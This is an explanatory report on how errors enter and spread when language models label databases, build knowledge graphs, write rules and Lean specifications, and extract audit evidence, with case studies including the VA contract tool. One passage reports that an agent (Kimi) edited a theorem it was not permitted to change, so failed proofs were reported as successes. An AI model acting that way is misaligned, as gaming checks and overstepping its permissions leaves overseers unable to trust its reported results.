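(0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282 = 0.49, or 49%

The estimate was 13% to 18% for labels based on other evidence and 28% to 30% for all curated labels. These figures depend heavily on the level of agreement assumed when there are no errors. If that level were 0.40 instead of 0.442, the 49% estimate would drop to 34%. Jones and colleagues reduced the risk of using a wrong value by estimating it in two ways, which gave nearly the same answer. But both methods rest on rough assumptions, and one treats Swiss-Prot's labels as perfect.

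Both studies are now old, and the newer measurements cover only one class of enzymes. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 representative sequences from that class in the laboratory. They inferred from the results and other evidence that at least 78% of the sequences in the class had the wrong label in BRENDA, a major enzyme database. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (2025) ran a new labelling program on the same class. The program did not assign the expected label to 86% of the sequences in the 2017 version of the database or to 90% of those in the 2019 version. This agrees with the laboratory result, but a program's failure to assign the expected label is weaker evidence than an experiment.

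One bad class is weak evidence about the average database, but the automated labelling that produced these errors continues. More than 100,000 bacterial genomes now depend on it, and *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (August 2026) warns that it is still prone to wrong labels, which then spread from one database to another.

### A simple model of copying

Suppose a database starts with 1,000 entries, 1% of them wrong, and doubles in size when software copies every entry once to label a new item. A label copied from a correct entry has a 2% chance of being wrong for the new item, a label copied from a wrong entry is always wrong, and nobody corrects any errors.

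After one doubling, half of the database consists of the old entries, with the same correct share as before. The other half consists of copies, whose correct share is 0.98 times as large. So

new correct share = old correct share × (1 + 0.98) / 2 = old correct share × 0.99

After ten doublings, the correct share is 0.99 × 0.99^10, or 89.5%, and the error rate has risen from 1% to about 10.5%.

The database now has 1,024,000 entries, and about 107,000 of them are wrong. About 18,700 of those come from new copying mistakes. Nearly all the rest, about five in six of the wrong entries, are accurate copies of entries that were already wrong. The ten original errors account for 10,240 of the wrong entries. A check that compares each new entry with the one it was copied from would therefore miss most of the errors.

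*Clustering the annotation space of proteins* (2005) cites an analysis suggesting that errors may spread exponentially as databases grow. In this model, the number of wrong entries more than doubles at each step, but the error rate rises by only about one percentage point.

Now suppose that after each doubling, people find and repair a fixed share *r* of the wrong entries. If *e* is the error rate before the doubling, then

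new error rate = (1 − *r*) × (0.01 + 0.99*e*)

The error rate stops changing when the repairs exactly offset the new and copied errors, which happens at

*e* = 0.01(1 − *r*) / (0.01 + 0.99*r*)

| Wrong entries repaired after each doubling | Error rate after ten doublings | Level at which the error rate settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 100% |
| 3% | 8.8% | 24.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
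| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 100% in the top row is only a mathematical limit. Half the entries would be wrong only after 68 doublings, and no database will grow that much. The bottom row matters more in practice. To keep the error rate at 1%, people would have to repair about half of all wrong entries every time the database doubled, because copying alone would nearly double a 1% error rate.

Actual repair rates can be much lower. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the wrong labels they had identified in NR and found three corrected and one removed. That is roughly the 3% row, although the time between the two checks may not match one doubling. NR is an archive, so generally only the people who submitted an entry can change it.

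The assumed 2% is also low compared with what Jones and colleagues found. Suppose specialists had copied from labels of which 15% were wrong, the middle of the range for labels not based on similarity. To end up with 49% wrong, they would have had to make errors in copying about 40% of the correct labels, leaving 51% correct (0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51). At that rate, each doubling of the database would multiply the correct share by 0.80, and a database that started with 1% errors would be about half wrong after three doublings.

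The model assumes that software copies every entry equally often. If it copies a few entries much more than others, the accuracy of the copied labels depends heavily on whether those few are right, which is a reason to review them first. Software that copied only from entries backed by experiments would avoid compounding errors, since every label would be one step from the evidence, but it would leave many proteins without a specific label.

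### Edges that language models extract

A language model builds a knowledge graph by reading text and writing down edges. It can invent an edge or drop a word that changes the meaning. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity. If the model misses the "not", the graph contains the edge (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity).

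*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports many kinds of error in a graph that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, built from summaries of diabetes research. In the study's medical vocabulary, a "finding site" is a part of the body, but the model gave "urban area" as a finding site of diabetes. It also linked diabetes to mammography because the two appeared in the same summary. It proposed seven relations between obesity and diabetes, including "part of" and "cause of", and the researchers accepted none of them. The only valid relation was "associated with".

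Some edges pointed the wrong way. For example, the model recorded stroke as the cause of a paradoxical embolism, which is a clot that crosses from the veins to the arteries and can cause a stroke. A rule limiting which types of things an edge may connect could reject "urban area" as a part of the body, but not this reversed edge, because both ends are medical conditions and either could in principle cause the other.

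Published error rates for such graphs differ widely. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, describe an AI agent that writes research reports and uses a graph of its findings to choose its next web searches. They examined all 6,014 edges from one round of work on 100 reports and found errors in 2.4%, or about 144. About 89 of these were related to the evidence but went beyond it, 39 had no basis in it, and 16 distorted the direction or meaning of a relation. In the diabetes graph, by contrast, as few as 43.0% of edges counted as valid.

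Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) separates three questions about an edge: whether the source supports it, whether it obeys the schema, and whether it contradicts other edges. Shi and colleagues asked about support, using passages and summaries that a language model had already taken from web pages as evidence. An edge that faithfully repeated a mistake in a summary would therefore have passed.

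Belova and colleagues mainly checked whether each edge used the medical vocabulary correctly. They gave a language model a list of edges without the source text, asked it whether each was valid ("yes", "no" or "maybe"), and counted only the "yes" answers. An edge can be true but invalid under the vocabulary's rules. For instance, a certain receptor is part of a human, but the rules require the edge to name the specific structure that contains it, such as the cell's outer membrane.

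The choice of judge also made a large difference. The table shows two models' verdicts on the same edges from Qwen's graph and from UMLS, a medical vocabulary that specialists maintain. A few edges received no verdict.

| Edges | Judge | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 43.0% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Built by Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.0 | 66.0% | 33.6% | 0.3% |
| From UMLS | Qwen3-32B | 53.4% | 10.0% | 34.7% |
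| From UMLS | Gemini 2.0 | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1.1% |

Qwen rejected nearly a third of the edges in its own graph, while Gemini rejected almost none of them. Qwen also rejected more than a third of the specialists' edges. With either judge, the specialists' edges look slightly worse than the model's if only "no" answers are counted, but better if "yes" answers are counted. The scores are useful for comparing graphs with the same judge and counting rule, but a score of 43.0% does not mean that 57% of the edges are false.

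These differences do not explain the whole gap. In a separate test, Belova and colleagues showed the judge the source text, and Qwen still accepted only 40.2% of the edges in its own graph. The instructions were strict, since an edge also had to fit its relation and add something medically meaningful. The graph was probably also worse, because Qwen3-32B was weaker than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the models behind the research agent, and had to use a specialised vocabulary. Shi and colleagues do not say who judged their edges or how strictly. Their 2.4% is best read as the rate for plain statements under a lenient definition.

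They also report that the agent corrected many errors during later searches. In one case it had recorded that media misrepresentation worsened legal barriers for transgender people. After finding new evidence, it reversed the edge to record the misrepresentation as a result of those barriers. Only seven faulty edges had influenced a search before the agent corrected them. This safeguard works because the agent keeps looking for new evidence on the same subject, which a program that only reads a finished graph does not do.

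### Queries that follow several edges

Suppose the furniture company wants to know whether it is connected to a firm under sanctions. The query follows five edges, from the company to a supplier, then to the supplier's parent company, a director of the parent, another firm linked to that director, and finally the sanctions list. If each edge has a 2.4% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.976^5, or 88.6%, so about 11% of such paths contain at least one wrong edge. With ten edges, the figure is 22%.

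The disagreement between judges also grows with path length. At Qwen's 31.4% rejection rate for the diabetes graph, 85% of five-edge paths would contain at least one rejected edge, compared with 1.5% at Gemini's rate of 0.3%.

When a query looks for a rare connection, the share of returned paths that rest on an error can be far higher than 11%. Very few suppliers have a real link to a sanctioned firm, but a false edge can make any of them appear to have one. False links can then outnumber real ones, just as false positives can outnumber real cases when a label is rare. False edges are also likely to act as shortcuts, because they can connect unrelated parts of the graph, so a program that looks for the shortest path will tend to find them.

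Missing edges cause the opposite mistake. If the model extracted 90% of the true edges, a real five-edge connection would be complete only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Otherwise, unless there was another route, the company's query would return the same empty result as if no connection existed.

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out that errors in a graph often go unnoticed until they cause wrong answers, and sometimes they don't cause any. In their small trial, when the software failed to retrieve the right edges, a capable language model could still answer correctly from what it had learned in training. That helps the person asking, but it hides the fault from anyone who tests the system only by its answers. A deterministic program that blocks payments to suppliers can't compensate in this way because it has no such knowledge.

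One response is to store fewer relations. Zhuang and colleagues propose a system that records only which names appear in which sentences and passages. When someone asks a question, a language model reads the original passages, which still contain the "not" in the sentence about Einstein. This suits questions that a language model will answer, but ordinary software needs explicit edges to run the sanctions query.

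### One wrong merge

A query can follow a chain only if the graph uses one node for each thing. Documents use many names for the same thing, and a model that reads them passage by passage often creates several nodes for it. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of separate nodes for "LLMs", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes". Many popular tools merge only names with similar spelling, so they leave these duplicates in place. If the furniture company's graph has two nodes for one supplier, a query for the total owed to that supplier may find only half the invoices.

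The software that Zheng and colleagues tested compares the descriptions of nodes, their neighbours in the graph, or both. If two nodes are similar enough, it keeps one at random, moves all the other's edges to it, and combines their descriptions. Merging nodes and deleting doubtful edges removed about 40% of the nodes and relations in several graphs, and the systems that used the graphs answered questions better. Merging is therefore worth doing, but the average improvement in answers does not show how many of the merges were wrong.

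Suppose there are two firms called Larsen Ltd, one that makes desks and one that makes lamps. The desk maker has 40 edges and the lamp maker has 60, all to different nodes. If the software merges the firms, each of the desk maker's 40 neighbours is two steps away from each of the lamp maker's 60. That creates 40 × 60 = 2,400 false connections, such as one between the desk maker's bank account and the lamp maker's unpaid fine. A single false edge between the two firms would create only 100 false two-step connections, 40 that end at the lamp maker and 60 that end at the desk maker. At an error rate of 2.4%, two or three of the 100 edges would be wrong before the merge, and the merge makes all 100 unreliable.

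A wrong merge is also harder to notice than a wrong edge. The invoice names Larsen Ltd, and the court record lists a fine owed by Larsen Ltd, so an auditor who compares each edge with its source will find that they agree. The mistake is in treating the two names as one firm. The 2.4% that Shi and colleagues measured covers only extracted edges, not errors from later merges.

One wrong merge can also lead to others. The merged node has a longer description and more neighbours than either firm had, so it may more closely resemble a third firm called Larsen. Even without a wrong merge, shared neighbours are an unreliable sign that two nodes are the same firm, because competing suppliers may have the same customers, bank and trade association.

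A more cautious design keeps both nodes and connects them with a "same as" edge, which someone can later delete, but Zheng and colleagues found that full merging often gave better answers. The research agent's graph merges the nodes, but each edge keeps the identifiers of the evidence behind it, so a person could still work out which Larsen a document referred to.

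## Rules, code and formal specifications written by models

In most of the examples so far, a model supplied facts and people had written the software that acted on them. Models also write the rules, from single eligibility conditions to whole workflows in code. A mistranslated clause causes a wrong decision in every case it applies to, rather than a single wrong payment like a misread invoice.

### An exception in the wrong place

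Suppose a city pays a heating grant. A household qualifies if its income is under €20,000 or if someone in it is over 75, unless it already receives a fuel allowance. The council meant the exception to apply to everyone, so that no household gets both payments. A model turns the sentence into this condition:

low income or over 75 and not fuel allowance

Most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so the software evaluates it as

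low income or (over 75 and not fuel allowance)

whereas the council meant

(low income or over 75) and not fuel allowance

The table shows the results for ten applicants.

| Applicants | Low income | Over 75 | Fuel allowance | Council's intention | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Pay | Pay |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Pay | Pay |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Pay | Pay |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
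| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse | **Pay** |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse | **Pay** |
| 2 | No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |

The model's rule wrongly pays three of the ten applicants, all low-income households that already receive the allowance. With 50,000 applicants in the same proportions, it would wrongly pay 15,000. The exception does work for a wealthier household with someone over 75, so an official who tested only that case would think the code was right.

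A wrong rule is easier to fix than 15,000 misread invoices because the whole mistake is in one line. Anyone who notices it can correct every future decision by adding a pair of brackets.

### A perfect score against the authored rules

Language models can struggle to apply nested exceptions directly, which is one reason to store the exceptions as rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules from legal texts and a solver, a deterministic program that evaluates logical formulas, applies them. The paper compares the solver with language models that read the law and decided each case directly. The 225 cases covered two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy.

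Under the spacecraft law, a crew member needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore meets the requirement, but in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person in every run. It wrongly rejected people in seven of the 68 spacecraft cases, and when the researchers ran those seven ten times each, it was wrong every time. A prompt that warned about exceptions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

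In April, the model available under the same name got only one case wrong with the original prompt. Unannounced changes like this are a good reason to use stored rules, which give the same answers until someone edits them.

The solver matched the expected answers in all 225 cases, but the same rules it ran also determined which answers counted as correct. Its perfect score shows that it applied the rules as written, not that the rules match the law. If the city used the model's code to work out the expected answers for its ten applicants, the code would score ten out of ten and still wrongly pay three households. The 225 cases also did not test how well a language model writes rules, because no language model wrote these rules.

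Simpson and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They guarantee only that the solver executes the rules correctly, and they note that no independent reviewer has checked the model-written rules against the law. An immigration solicitor on the team wrote the citizenship cases, but the lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist checked them. On one later insurance case, three of the four model setups disagreed with the solver. They count this as a mistake by the models, and they may be right, since commentary in the source text describes the gap in cover that decides the case. But if they had misread the policy, the solver would still have scored perfectly.

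They also ran a more informative test on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions with answers from outside the company. A model wrote the rules from the official task descriptions, a model extracted the facts of each case, and the solver applied the rules. The results matched 900 of 949 reference answers (94.8%), more than any of three language models working alone. The system's lead reached 41 percentage points on one of three tasks with multi-part legal tests. However, the team had picked those three tasks because they suited the system, and had used test cases from them while refining it. On the other six tasks, which were chosen at random, the system's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance.

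All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the system and is piloting it in immigration cases, where solicitors make the decisions.

### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians and some programmers write statements and their proofs in the formal language of a proof assistant, the best known of which is Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Readers can therefore treat the proof as correct without going through it. They still have to judge whether the statement is the one they intended, because the kernel doesn't compare it with the original theorem in ordinary language.

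A formal specification states what a program must do for every permitted input, and a proof can show that the program meets it. If the specification is wrong, the program can do the wrong thing even when the proof is valid.

Reviewing a theorem's statement usually takes far less reading than reviewing its proof. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that lists the definitions a person has to read because they can change the theorem's meaning, and leaves out anything that appears only in proofs. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this cut the list from 227 items to 14. In a project on the prime number theorem, the lists for eight main theorems went from 213–315 items each to one or two.

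The reduction is smaller where most of the content is in the definitions, averaging only 27% in a project on digital signatures. The tool also leaves out Lean's standard library and the main mathematical library, Mathlib, on the assumption that their definitions are right. The reduction is in the number of items, not hours, so a few subtle definitions may still take a long time to review.

### How a statement can differ from the intended one

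A missing assumption can turn a true theorem into a false statement. In one competition problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found that an early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false.

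If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, such as that a number is both below 3 and above 5, any conclusion follows. In one real case, the theorem was about a sequence of letters that repeats every *N* letters, where *N* is the smallest such number. The Lean version assumed that the sequence does not match itself when shifted by any number of letters below *N*, but it did not exclude zero. A shift of zero leaves any sequence unchanged, so the assumption could never hold and the theorem was trivial to prove.

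The order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers, also matters. For every whole number, there is a larger one. Swapping the two phrases produces the false claim that there is one whole number larger than every other.

Sometimes the formal version has a different goal from the original. In one problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to find the value of a function at one point, but the Lean version required only a formula linking each value to the one before it, which is a step towards the answer. An AI system called Aristotle solved a Lean version of problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the system found an easy proof.

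Default meanings are harder to spot because the formula can look right. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction has to return a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The statement "*n* − 1 is less than *n*" is therefore true for every positive *n* but false at 0, where it becomes "0 is less than 0". Similarly, if a model does not specify the number type, Lean treats 3/2 as whole-number division, which gives 1, so "3/2 = 1" has a valid proof.

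One problem in the FormalMath benchmark includes the claim that every number of the form *a*² + 1 also has the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, since *b* = *a* + 2 always works. For *a* = 1 the number is 2, and *b* = 3 gives 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. In Lean's natural numbers, however, 9 − 12 is 0, so *b* = 3 gives 5. No other value of *b* gives 2 either, so the claim is false in Lean.

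Lean's default settings can also hide a model's typos. Lean may treat an undeclared symbol as a new hidden parameter, so a file with a mistyped name can still pass Lean's checks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off so that such a file fails at once.

People tend to notice false statements because every attempt to prove them fails. A statement that is too weak, or that has contradictory assumptions, is easier to prove than the intended one, and Lean accepts its proof like any other.

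### Two audits of Lean benchmarks

In their June 2026 audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five benchmarks that developers use to test how well models prove theorems. The audit covered 13 released versions with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. Their software searched for risky patterns, such as a division whose denominator might be zero, and reported each one unless Lean could prove it harmless. The software also looked for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions.

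The search produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person would still have to assess, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction in the natural numbers. In 398 cases the software produced a Lean-checkable certificate that the problem was defective. Of these, 208 came from one benchmark, ProverBench, which had used axioms or unproved placeholders 199 times. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so if a problem's own statement is an axiom, a model can "solve" the problem by citing it.

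These counts do not separate statements that people wrote from those that models wrote, although the paper notes that most such benchmarks begin with a model's translation. The counts also are not error rates, because one fault can appear in several versions of a benchmark.

The faults made some scores too low and others too high. The researchers gave two small proving models 20 problems with certified faults, before and after correction. Neither model solved any of the faulty versions, which were unprovable. One solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, where some statements were too weak, correcting them lowered the models' scores.

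*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) shows more clearly who made the errors. It audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. Three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each wrote their own specification from the description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If the two differed, the agent had to explain which was wrong or argue that both were reasonable readings of the description.

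The audit identified 80 flawed references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every one. Claude's runs supplied the original verdicts, but the other two agents between them also found the reference at fault in 77 of 81 cases, which include one faulty helper function. In 48 of the 80, the person who wrote the reference made a mistake expressing the idea in Lean. Twelve references had missing brackets, the same kind of mistake as in the heating-grant rule.

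Another 15 confused "and" with "if". Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list. The specification should require that if the list has any numbers, the result is the largest. If it instead requires that the list has numbers and that the result is the largest, no program can meet it, because the condition fails when the list is empty.

The models made fewer mistakes, and of different kinds. On the first run, Claude's specifications had errors in ten tasks, mostly missing requirements. The number of affected tasks fell to two after the researchers added written guidelines, example uses and test cases. GPT-5.4 and Kimi made more errors than Claude. The true numbers may be higher, because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's results. Even so, a model's specification is not necessarily worse than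 a person's.

Comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of the flaws, while writing a program and trying to prove it met the reference exposed only about half. On 34 of the 81 flawed tasks, Claude wrote a program and proved it met the flawed specification. This happened in 13 of the 17 tasks where the flaw made the specification too weak, but in only 21 of the other 64. These proofs are valid, but they could give someone false confidence in a faulty program.

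The audit also shows why someone must check that the statement has not changed during the proof attempt. In early runs, Kimi often edited text it was not allowed to change, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Because of some of these edits, failed attempts were reported as successes until the researchers used software to restore the original text.

### Checking the meaning

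The simplest check is to test a rule or specification on cases with known answers. This catches the heating-grant error only if one of the cases is a low-income household with the allowance. A study that Sosso and colleagues cite ran automatically generated tests on CLEVER's 161 specifications and found 18 defective. This is far fewer than the 80 that the agents found by comparison.

Searching for counterexamples catches false statements well, such as the one about midpoints. A related check is to try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Neither can detect a statement that is true but weaker than intended, because such a statement has no counterexample and its assumptions are consistent.

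Another method is to have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language so that someone can compare it with the original. Readers who don't know Lean can use this method, but *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the translation can hide the error. A model might translate Lean's *n* − 1 as "*n* minus one", which looks right but omits that the result is 0 when *n* is 0.

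Lean can also check whether a new statement is equivalent to a reference, but this assumes that the reference is right and that there is only one reasonable reading. In 13 CLEVER tasks, the reference was sound, but the agents' specifications followed a different reasonable reading of the description, so the benchmark gave the agents no credit. A wrong specification can also pass if the reference contains the same error, as happened with three specifications in the audit. CLEVER's test also counts any two specifications as equivalent if no program can meet either, and Claude produced two such proofs.

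*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the reference theorem into simpler consequences. If the theorem is "if A, then B and C", these could be "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". A model's statement passes if it implies every consequence and the consequences together imply it. A version that leaves out C fails because it does not imply "if A, then C". A version that adds a claim fails because the consequences do not imply that claim.

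On the statements the researchers compared, this method agreed with expert judgements 98.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a standard equivalence check and 17.8% for treating every statement that Lean accepted as correct. The best system they tested, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, produced a statement and proof that Lean accepted for 61.8% of 178 advanced problems, but only 11.2% of its outputs also had the intended meaning. The problems ranged from postgraduate to research level, so the gap is probably much narrower for simple statements. The method relies on a reference, and the researchers withdrew one problem because its reference was wrong.

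When there is no reference, a model can compare the formal statement directly with the prose. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to do this, using correct statements into which Claude Sonnet 4 had inserted errors. On their own test set, 93% of the statements it flagged were wrong, and it found 84% of the wrong ones. Those figures fell to 55% and 65% on a separate set in which the errors occurred naturally and about a third of the statements were wrong. At those rates, the model would find about 196 of the 300 errors in a set of 900 statements, miss 104 and flag about 162 correct statements.

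The high scores on the group's own test also look less impressive because three quarters of the statements in it were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged almost every statement and still had an F1 score of 0.858, compared with 0.881 for the trained model.

In the June audit, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors in 92 difficult problems, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Its warnings can help choose what a specialist should review, if the specialist has time to check about three false alarms for every real error.

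A more detailed approach links each phrase of the prose to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, so that a condition with no counterpart stands out. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had four specialists do this for 460 items, then tested eight models on the same task. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding errors, but it found every error in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more.

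Many of the missed errors depended on text elsewhere in the source. For example, a linear algebra textbook explains early on that its theorems cover both real and complex numbers. A later exercise does not repeat this, and its Lean version covered only complex numbers. One group of experts had accepted that version as a reference before another group judged it wrong. A reviewer who compared the exercise with its Lean version phrase by phrase, without the earlier chapter, could not have found the error.

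Models also seldom flag items that lack such context. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from some items, leaving 85 that could not be decided from the remaining text. The best model flagged only 28.2% of these as undecidable, and models often gave a definite verdict instead.

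## Audits that work from model-extracted evidence

People who check a Lean statement usually have the original wording beside it, but an auditor who works from a model-extracted table may never open the documents. Auditors traditionally check whether a company has recorded its sales correctly by reading a sample of its contracts. A model can read every contract and list its value, length and refund terms, so the auditor gets some information about all of them but weaker evidence about each one.

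### Two directions of testing

Suppose the furniture company has 100 sales contracts and the model skips five of them, so its table has 95 rows.

The auditor can test from record to document by picking rows and comparing each with its contract, which accountants often call vouching. This reveals false entries, such as a refund clause that doesn't exist or a value with an extra zero. But the five missing contracts, like the skipped invoice, have no rows to pick, so the auditor won't find them even by checking all 95 rows.

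Testing from document to record, often called tracing, means picking contracts from the original files and looking for their rows. If the auditor picks *n* of the 100 contracts at random, the chance of including at least one of the missing five is

1 − (ways to choose *n* from the 95 recorded contracts) / (ways to choose *n* from all 100)

| Contracts picked from the files | Chance of finding at least one omission |
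|---|---|
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 45 | 95% |

If the company keeps a numbered register of its contracts, software can compare the register with the table and list all five at once. That works only for contracts with no row in the table. If the model recorded a contract but overlooked its refund clause, someone can find the error only by reading a contract marked "no refund terms". If the sales staff never filed a contract, the auditor has to start from other records, such as customers' payments.

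Missing evidence also led an AI tool that audits research papers to overlook flaws. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which was designed for studies that compare places that adopted a policy with places that didn't. For each of 11 requirements, such as evidence that the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, software searches the paper for relevant passages and GPT-4o judges whether they are adequate. The researchers planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a short invented study, and the tool found eight. In the other three cases, they had deleted the evidence, the search found nothing, and the tool recorded "unknown". When GPT-4o read the full text for each requirement instead, it found all 11 flaws.

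An "unknown" assessment, like an empty field, can mean either that the paper lacks the evidence or that the search missed it. On 26 real economics papers, about 40% of the assessments were "unknown".

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In February 2025 an executive order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had tens of thousands. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, began work at the VA on 17 March. He had no background in government or health care. On his second day he finished the first version of an AI tool that flagged contracts. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the flagged contracts, and published its findings in June 2025.

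The tool made two passes over each contract. In the first, an OpenAI model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, the model classified the contract as "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel, or not munchable. Both times the software gave the model only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which contain little more than summary information. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

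The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the errors occurred because the software sometimes supplied an outdated version of the contract and the model sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in public databases such as USASpending, so a model didn't need to extract them.

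Arithmetic would have exposed the problem. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts add up to $37.4 billion. Less than two weeks before Lavingia arrived, the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) had valued all its nearly 90,000 contracts at just over $67 billion. About 1% of the contracts were very unlikely to account for more than half of that total. The same value repeated 1,100 times was also a warning sign.

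The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. One covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model's first pass correctly abstained, recording "not found" in every field. The second pass treated this lack of information as a reason to cancel and labelled the contract "munchable", reasoning that it had no evidence of direct clinical support.

The prompt also pushed the model toward flagging too many contracts. ProPublica found that the prompt included clarifications based on contracts the model had previously missed, but none based on contracts it had wrongly flagged.

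### What the human review covered

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said no contract was terminated "without human review". He gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and he said staff later corrected the wrong values. He also said he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its results. The department's press secretary said cancellations followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, and called using such a review a "commonsense precedent".

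If staff did review every flagged contract, they could have caught the mistake about the ceiling lifts, but they could also have missed it if they relied on the model's summary or had too little time to look further. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that the tool caused those cancellations, since staff may have had other reasons. The tool also can't have caused all of that spring's cancellations, because the department had announced 585 of them before Lavingia started.

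ProPublica reported that in June 2025 two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and raised the use of AI in their request. The inspector general's report, released in September 2026, covered 2,210 contract actions (a contract can include several, such as separate orders), according to Mordowanec (2026) in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. The department had terminated 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775.

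The report also describes some rushed reviews. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) recounts that on 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review, get approved and report on in less than 11 hours, or one every 38 seconds across the department. Some offices didn't finish, and one director told investigators that they were ordered to go ahead with the terminations anyway. This shows that a policy of human review does not guarantee enough time for one, but it is not evidence of how staff treated Lavingia's list, because he wrote the tool almost a month later. The inspector general nevertheless found that the terminations generally met the legal requirements (Heckman, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, 2026).

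The department's figures for Congress contained even larger errors. Its May 2025 list totaled about $121 billion, more than a quarter of its annual budget. The list valued a contract worth about $85 million at $44.8 billion, according to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025). The inspector general found another, worth $74 million, listed at more than $21 billion. Bureaucracy Times attributes the inflated values to a dashboard that miscalculated them and to officials who did not know contracting terms. Conventional software and people can therefore produce errors as bad as the model's, and there is no good reason to assume that the AI tool caused these.

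A later list, from July 2025, claimed 1,667 contracts that the department had terminated or was terminating. Investigators could confirm only 366. Most of the others had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. The investigators found these false entries by checking listed contracts against the underlying documents. Bureaucracy Times suggests that the contract actions they reviewed came from the department's own lists. If so, the review could not have found a termination missing from all of those lists.

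It remains unclear how many cancellations the tool influenced, how many of its values staff corrected, and whether the reviewers read the contracts or only the model's output. To find out, investigators would need a record for each contract of the tool's original entry, what each reviewer saw and changed, and the final decision.

### The Financial Reporting Council's guidance

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published advice in March 2026 for the teams that build AI tools at audit firms. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five kinds of deficient output from language models:

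- hallucinations, or fabricated information
- omissions
- distortions of meaning or emphasis
- faulty reasoning
- inconsistencies, either within an output or with earlier ones

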